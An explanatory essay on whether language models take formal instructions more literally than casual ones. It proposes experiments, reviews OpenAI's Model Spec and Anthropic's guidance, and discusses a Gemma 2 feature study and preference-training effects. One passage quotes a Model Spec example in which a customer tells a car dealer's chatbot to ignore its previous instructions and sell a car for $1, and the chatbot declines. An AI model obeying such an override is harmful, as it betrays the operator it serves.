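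### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test needs instructions that lead to visibly different actions when read literally and when read liberally. The landlord's letter is one example, since a model would repair the third paragraph only if it read the instruction liberally. Another might be a request to cancel a room booking when the meeting invitation still names the room. A model that read this request liberally would also correct the invitation.

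Neither the literal nor the liberal reading of a test instruction should be obviously right. A pilot with neutral wording could select the instructions that the model reads each way at least 30% of the time. If a model always reads an instruction liberally, changing the register can't make its reading more liberal.

Each item would then appear in versions that combine formality with politeness. These four each have nine words:

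| Register | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Formal, blunt | Remove the second paragraph from the letter attached below. |
| Formal, polite | Please remove the second paragraph from the attached letter. |
| Casual, blunt | ok take the second paragraph out of this letter |
| Casual, polite | pls take the second paragraph out of this letter |

All four are direct commands, which avoids the main weakness of the email study. A separate set could rephrase each as a "could you" question to measure the effect of indirectness. The experimenter would also need to match token counts and write several versions for each register, because a single sentence can do better for reasons unrelated to register.

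Blunt commands are the natural baseline because most people write that way. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, 81.5% of users were blunt, 11.6% neutral and 5.6% polite. Rude and deferential users together made up 1.3%, so those registers matter less in practice.

The model should also receive different information about the writer:

1. In the first condition, it gets no information.
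2. In the second, a note says that this writer means instructions exactly as worded.
3. In the third, a note says that this writer words instructions loosely and welcomes related fixes.
4. In the fourth, a note says that an app chose the tone of the message at random.

The second and third conditions show whether the model can adjust at all. If it repairs the letter equally often for both writers, it ignores even a plain description of what the writer wants, so we can conclude little from the absence of a register effect. If it adjusts to the notes but not to register, it can read more or less literally but doesn't use tone to decide how literally to read.

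The fourth condition tests why a register effect occurs. A tone chosen at random gives no information about the writer, so a model that uses register as evidence should stop responding to it. If the effect remains, it more likely comes from a learned habit or directly from the wording. Stating the writer's habits is a less clean test, because the note might push nearly every reply towards one reading and hide any remaining effect of register.

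A program could score the result by comparing the letter before and after, as in UnderSpecBench. It would sort each run into one of five outcomes: the literal edit alone, the literal edit plus the expected repair, a clarifying question, no action, or anything else. Let *L* be the share of literal edits and *B* the share of liberal ones. The shift towards literal reading in the formal register is then:

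shift = [(L_formal − L_casual) − (B_formal − B_casual)] / 2

Suppose casual prompts lead to 45% literal and 45% liberal edits, and formal prompts to 60% and 30%. The shift toward literal reading is the average of the rise in literal edits and the fall in liberal ones, (15 + 15)/2, or 15 percentage points. If formal prompts instead caused more failures and left 40% of each, the shift would be (−5 + 5)/2, or zero. The measure therefore does not register a general loss of competence, as long as the two readings are about equally common under casual prompts. Clarifying questions need a separate count, since asking may be the best response when the two readings are equally plausible.

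The number of items matters more than the number of reruns. If the shift varies between items with a standard deviation of 30 points, an experimenter needs about 280 items for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points, and about 70 items for a shift of 10. The real standard deviation is unknown, so the experimenter would have to estimate it from the pilot.

Human assistants should be given the same tasks and notes to see whether they also repair the casual writer's letter more often. If they do, a model that does so is interpreting the request much as a person would; if not, the model has learned a distinction that people don't make when they follow instructions.

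## Whether the behaviour is designed, inferred or a by-product of training

Suppose such an experiment showed that a model repairs the landlord's letter more often for casual writers than for formal ones. There would be three main explanations:

- The developers wanted the model to treat register as a sign of how literally people mean their instructions, and trained it to do so.
- The model estimates from the register how exactly the writer means the instruction, and acts on that estimate.
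- The model has a habit that nobody planned. Casual wording happened to go with liberal readings in its training data, and it learned the association.

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, developers might train a model to consider context without thinking about tone, and the model might learn to infer intent from tone. The inference would then be a by-product of a broader design. Evidence of design has to come from the developers' documents and training materials, while only experiments on the model can show whether it infers intent from tone.

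### A note that contradicts the register

An experimenter could add "I type carelessly but mean exactly what I say" to both the formal and casual versions of an instruction. This note tells the model how precise the writer is and also explains away the careless typing.

| Explanation | Prediction with the note | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Whatever the developers specified, which would normally be that an explicit note outranks a hint from tone | Documents or training examples, older than the model, that name register as a cue |
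| Inferred | The model reads both versions equally literally | The effect also disappears when an app has chosen the tone |
| By-product | The gap between the versions remains | A matching pattern in the training data |

The note can therefore distinguish an inference from a habit, but it can't show whether anyone intended either.

A very effective note would make the effect of casual wording hard to detect. For example, a model might make the literal edit for 60% of formal prompts and 45% of casual ones without the note. The odds of a literal edit would then be 1.5 to 1 and 0.82 to 1, so casual wording would divide the odds by about 1.8. If the note raises the formal figure to 85% and the habit still divides the odds by 1.8, the casual figure will be 76%. An experimenter would need about 270 different instructions in each register for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If the note raises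 the formal figure to 98%, the casual figure will be 96%, and the same chance of detection would require more than 1,600 instructions in each register. A milder note, such as "I'm usually quite exact", might work better.

The experimenter should also try the opposite note: "I write formally out of habit, but feel free to use your judgement." A model that infers intent should then interpret the formal prompt more liberally.

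A user who tells a model that they mean exactly what they say may still make typos. If they then write "delete teh second paragrpah", the model should recognise the misspelled words, delete that paragraph and change nothing else.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the edition of October 27, 2025, the section "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions" tells the assistant to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its literal wording. Its examples of context are contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history.

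This section doesn't mention tone, formality or politeness. "Contextual cues" is broad enough to include them, but the rule doesn't specify how they should affect interpretation. A model could read casual instructions either more liberally or more literally without breaking it.

Elsewhere in the same edition, OpenAI does name tone as a cue for the style of the reply. The assistant should sound professional by default, but users can change this through their subject matter or tone. Two of the examples use prompts that differ in little but register. If a user writes "Hello.", the right reply is "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and "Yo! What's up?" is a violation. If the user writes "yooooooooo", "Yo! What's up?" is the right reply and the more formal greeting is a violation.

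OpenAI designed at least some style matching, and some of it may come from the system prompt rather than from training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) include a January 2026 change to the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's personality in ChatGPT, partly to help the model adapt its tone to the context. An experimenter who uses the same model in another product, without that system prompt, might measure less style matching.

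The Model Spec also ranks its rules by how easily a user can override them. Guidelines, which include the rule about a professional tone, are the easiest to override. The February 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) already allowed context to override them without an explicit request. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Users can't override the rules about the letter and spirit of instructions and about limiting side effects, which have the highest rank. Under this scheme, a chatty message can make the reply chattier, but the model must still consider the exact wording and take care before it deletes something.

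Defaults such as truthfulness rank between the two, and only an explicit instruction can change them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says they shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". A casual medical question should therefore get as accurate an answer as a formal one, but it is less clear whether the answer should be as thorough, because thoroughness is only a guideline. An example in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec suggests how a casual answer can keep its substance. A user typing in lower case asks for the gist of how encrypted messaging works, and the approved reply names the Diffie–Hellman key exchange but explains it in everyday words.

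OpenAI also limits how liberally the assistant may interpret instructions. According to the October 2025 edition, the assistant must not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. If a user describes a conflict with a colleague, the assistant can suggest a message but must not send it. In the landlord's letter, repairing "For that reason" arguably follows from deleting the paragraph before it, but rewriting the rest of the letter doesn't. Both limits are the same whether the request begins with "hey" or "Dear assistant".

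The rules come closest to treating surface form as evidence of intent when they deal with mistakes. If a forgotten "not" or a contradiction suggests that the user mistyped, the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. This matches the noisy-channel account. The rule gives no reason to take a message full of harmless typos less literally.

Wording an instruction forcefully gives it no extra authority. In one example, a customer writes in capitals to a car dealer's chatbot, telling it to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1. The chatbot should decline because the dealer's instructions outrank the customer's.

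Later editions of the Model Spec don't seem to tell models to use a prompt's register to judge how literally to take it, though the latest edition may have changed the rules on style. OpenAI's release notes describe a December 2025 update on teenage users and an August 2026 update that mainly covers teenage users, false premises and the limits of what models can do. Neither description mentions register. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, includes a larger revision of October 29, 2026. This revision organizes the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, clarifies how models should understand that intent, and retires most of the detailed guidance on style. The announcement doesn't list the retired passages, but the two greetings could well be among them.

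Anthropic takes a similar position in its January 2026 constitution for Claude, where it asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. In both examples, the right reading depends on the task and would be the same however formally the request was worded.

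These documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what their models do. In its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the document, which usually describes behaviour that OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead and doesn't cover the whole of training. A company's instructions to its raters could mention register even if its public documents don't. On the public evidence, developers designed models to match register and to look beyond literal wording, but there is no sign that they designed them to use register in deciding how to look beyond that wording.

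### Literalness by model version and effort

In its guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic attributes how literally a model follows instructions to the model version and the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a reply. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than its predecessor, particularly at low effort.

One possible reason effort has an effect is that a liberal reading takes more work. Repairing the landlord's letter requires noticing that "For that reason" no longer refers to anything. A model that does less reasoning may miss this, and its edit will look literal even though it did no reasoning about what the writer wanted.

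OpenAI describes differences between its models less directly. In its release notes, it says that GPT-4.1 is better than GPT-4o at following instructions precisely, and that GPT-5.4 delivers what users ask for "with less back and forth". Following instructions precisely isn't quite the same as taking them literally, since a model can meet every stated requirement and still make a sensible correction. Less back and forth could mean that the model interprets requests more accurately, or just that it makes more guesses and produces fewer clarifying questions.

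Developers change how literally their models interpret instructions, but none of this guidance suggests that they change it by different amounts for formal and casual prompts. A new version could interpret both kinds of prompt more literally.

Settings can also change by accident. In January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings and accidentally shortened it at a third. It restored the third setting on February 4. If thinking time affects how literally OpenAI's models read instructions, as effort does for Claude, the accident may have changed how literally GPT-5.2 read them for a few weeks.

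### Features for informal language in Gemma 2

Researchers can also look for register inside the model, as Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) did with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B in *A Universal Vibe*.

At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of features. The one in this study had 131,072 features, but only a few are active for any one token, which makes it easier to work out what each feature responds to. Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern of numbers it contributes to the model's internal state when active.

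The researchers needed features that respond to informal language and not merely to slang words. They therefore chose words with both a slang and a literal sense, such as "fire" in "That movie was straight fire" and "there was a big fire in London". They collected 8,621 examples in English, Hebrew and Russian, and looked only at the model's internal state on the word itself. For each feature *i*, they calculated:

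Δᵢ = P(feature *i* is active | slang) − P(feature *i* is active | literal)

They ranked the features by this difference in each language and compared the top 100. At layer 20, ten features were on all three lists. At layer 9, nine were. When the researchers shuffled the labels "slang" and "literal" 10,000 times, the three lists shared fewer than one feature on average and never more than seven, so the overlap isn't due to chance. These are two of the ten shared features at layer 20, with the percentage of slang and literal tokens on which each was active:

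| Language | Feature 35440, slang | Feature 35440, literal | Feature 93521, slang | Feature 93521, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.9 | 7.8 | 40.7 | 1.0 |
| Hebrew | 24.0 | 2.8 | 13.4 | 0.3 |
| Russian | 28.8 | 1.3 | 43.0 | 1.0 |

Across the three languages combined, 97% of the tokens that activate feature 93521 are slang, but it activates on only 24% of slang tokens. No single feature detects all slang, and most of the features on the lists aren't shared between languages. At layer 20, 210 of them were on the list for just one language.

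Kialy and colleagues then tested whether the shared features affect what the model writes. They averaged the directions of the ten features, scaled the result to length 1 to get a vector *v*, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state *h* at every token the model generated:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α should make the text more casual and a negative one more formal. The model completed 20 openings, such as "Yo, that party was". With formal steering, it continued "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", and with informal steering it wrote "LIT last night!"

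GPT-4o mini scored the formality of the completions from 0 to 1. Formality fell as the steering became more informal, both in the three languages used to find the features and in six others: German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic. In those six, the average score fell from 0.55 with the strongest formal steering to 0.25 with the strongest informal steering. Vectors made from random features had almost no effect in English or German, the two languages in which the researchers tried them.

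This is good evidence that Gemma 2 has features connected with informality in more than one language. It is less certain that they represent informality alone. Calling a film "straight fire" also praises it, so the features may partly represent enthusiasm or praise, and Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the slang and literal uses differ in meaning and emotion as well as register. The Hebrew data are also narrow, with five words supplying 79% of the slang. Because the researchers pooled all the words, a feature that just responds to a word used mostly as slang could rank highly, although it would count as shared only if it ranked highly in all three languages.

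The formality scores have weaknesses too. People checked them in only four of the nine languages. The human ratings correlated with GPT-4o mini's at 0.80 in German but only 0.37 in Russian.

### Why a register feature doesn't explain literalness

To infer from a prompt's register how literally to take it, a model has to detect the register, estimate from it how exactly the writer means the words, and let that estimate affect its response. The Gemma study provides evidence for the first step. That evidence doesn't favour any of the three explanations, because a model trained on purpose to read casual prompts liberally, or one that does so as an accidental habit, would also have to tell casual prompts from formal ones.

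The steering results don't fill the gap, because they are closer to evidence of style matching than of interpretation. The researchers identified the features while the model was reading slang, but changed them while it was writing and measured only how formal its sentences were. Many casual instructions also contain no slang, so it isn't clear that "can you cut the 2nd paragraph" would activate these features.

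A feature may affect the model differently under strong steering than on an ordinary prompt. A better experiment would give the model a neutral instruction to delete the paragraph and add the informal vector only while the model reads that instruction. If the model then repaired the letter more often, and random vectors of the same size did not have this effect, that would show that the features can influence how the model interprets the instruction.

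The experimenter could then suppress the features while the model reads a casual prompt. If the model had been repairing the letter more often for casual writers and suppression removed this difference, the features would be part of its normal cause. Suppressing them on formal prompts too would show whether suppression damages the model more generally, as switching off the "typo neurons" did in other Gemma 2 models.

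Repeating both experiments with the note about careless typing would help identify the mechanism. The prompt would still be casual, so the features should still be active. If the model uses register as evidence about the writer, they should no longer affect the reading, because the note makes that evidence useless. They would still affect it if the model is responding out of habit.

An experimenter could also look in the model's internal state for an estimate of what the user intends. They could give the model many instructions with notes such as "follow this to the letter" or "fix anything related", and find the direction in that state that separates the two groups. If casual wording without a note moved the state in the "fix anything" direction, this would be some evidence that the model estimates intent. The experimenter would still have to show that changing the estimate changes the edit.

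### Habits from pretraining text

A model could learn to take formal instructions more literally than casual ones just by predicting text. Contracts and technical manuals contain formal instructions that people are supposed to follow exactly. On a web forum, someone who casually asks how to fix a line of code may get two other errors fixed as well. A model trained on both might follow a formal instruction exactly and give extra help with a casual one, without inferring anything about the writer. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring how people respond to formal and casual instructions in real training text.

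Training data can produce differences between registers that no one intended. For example, models' lower scores in formal Javanese are probably an unintended result of how seldom people write it. However, those scores measure how well models understand a register, not how literally they interpret it.

*Formality is Favored*, a 2024 study by Li, Cao and others that Kialy and colleagues cite, found that models trained on texts that contradict one another tend to learn the version in the more formal texts. Such a model might also rely more on the exact words of a formal instruction. But treating a text as reliable doesn't require following it literally, since a model could accept everything in a formal letter and still infer that its author would welcome a correction.

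Kialy and colleagues also claim that the later stages of training overwhelmingly favour standard, edited text, though they didn't examine any training data themselves. If they are right, casual prompts are less like the examples on which a model learned to follow instructions. We would then expect its behaviour on casual prompts to be less reliable, rather than consistently more liberal. It might miss an obvious correction on one prompt and rewrite half the letter on the next.

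### How later training could create the effect

Preference training could turn a slight preference among raters into a large effect of register on a model's outputs. Suppose raters compare two edits of the landlord's letter, one with the repair and one without. They prefer the repaired version 60% of the time when the request is casual and have no preference when it is formal.

Developers often use such choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. In the usual method, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply to the other. The repair therefore scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher for casual requests and no higher for formal ones. In theory, training then moves the model towards these probabilities:

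P(reply) ∝ P₀(reply) × e^(score/β)

P₀ is the probability before preference training, and β sets how strongly the training discourages changes to the model. Suppose the model originally made the repair half the time for both casual and formal requests. After training, it would make the repair for 69% of casual requests with β = 0.5, and for 98% with β = 0.1. For formal requests, the rate would stay at 50%. Real training usually stops short of the theoretical result, but a slight preference in the raters' choices could still have an obvious effect on the model's behaviour.

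In this example, the raters may have inferred that casual writers would like the repair, while the model may have learned only to make the repair for them. On ordinary prompts, it would behave like a model that makes the inference itself. Adding the note about careless typing could distinguish the two, because training on the raters' preference would not have covered how to treat a casual writer who claims to be exact.

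OpenAI warns in general terms that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. If most hasty messages in the training data came from people who welcomed repairs to their letters, the rule "repair the letter when the message is hasty" would work in training. It would fail for a lawyer on a train who types "cut para 2 only" and wants nothing else changed.

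Comparing a model before and after each stage of training would show where an effect of register comes from. Existing comparisons measure other things, and their results don't agree. Later training made Llama 2 much more sensitive to rude prompts and made Gemma 3 copy less of the user's vocabulary, while instruction tuning barely changed how many points models lose to typos. So we can't assume that later training generally strengthens or weakens a model's response to surface form.

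Literalness is also hard to compare in this way, because a model that has only been pretrained may continue the landlord's letter instead of editing it. Solved examples in the prompt would help it edit, but they would also show it how literal to be. Comparing a model after instruction tuning with the same model after preference training would be easier, since both versions can follow the request. Open models such as OLMo 2 would be suitable, because their developers release the versions from both stages.

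Even a complete training history might not neatly separate the behaviour developers designed from the behaviour they didn't. OpenAI once told its models to show their working before answering hard problems, but its newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning and don't need the rule. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, it may change either the model or the Spec. If users liked a model that interpreted casual requests liberally, the company could add that behaviour to the Spec, and it would then seem planned to anyone who read only the latest version.
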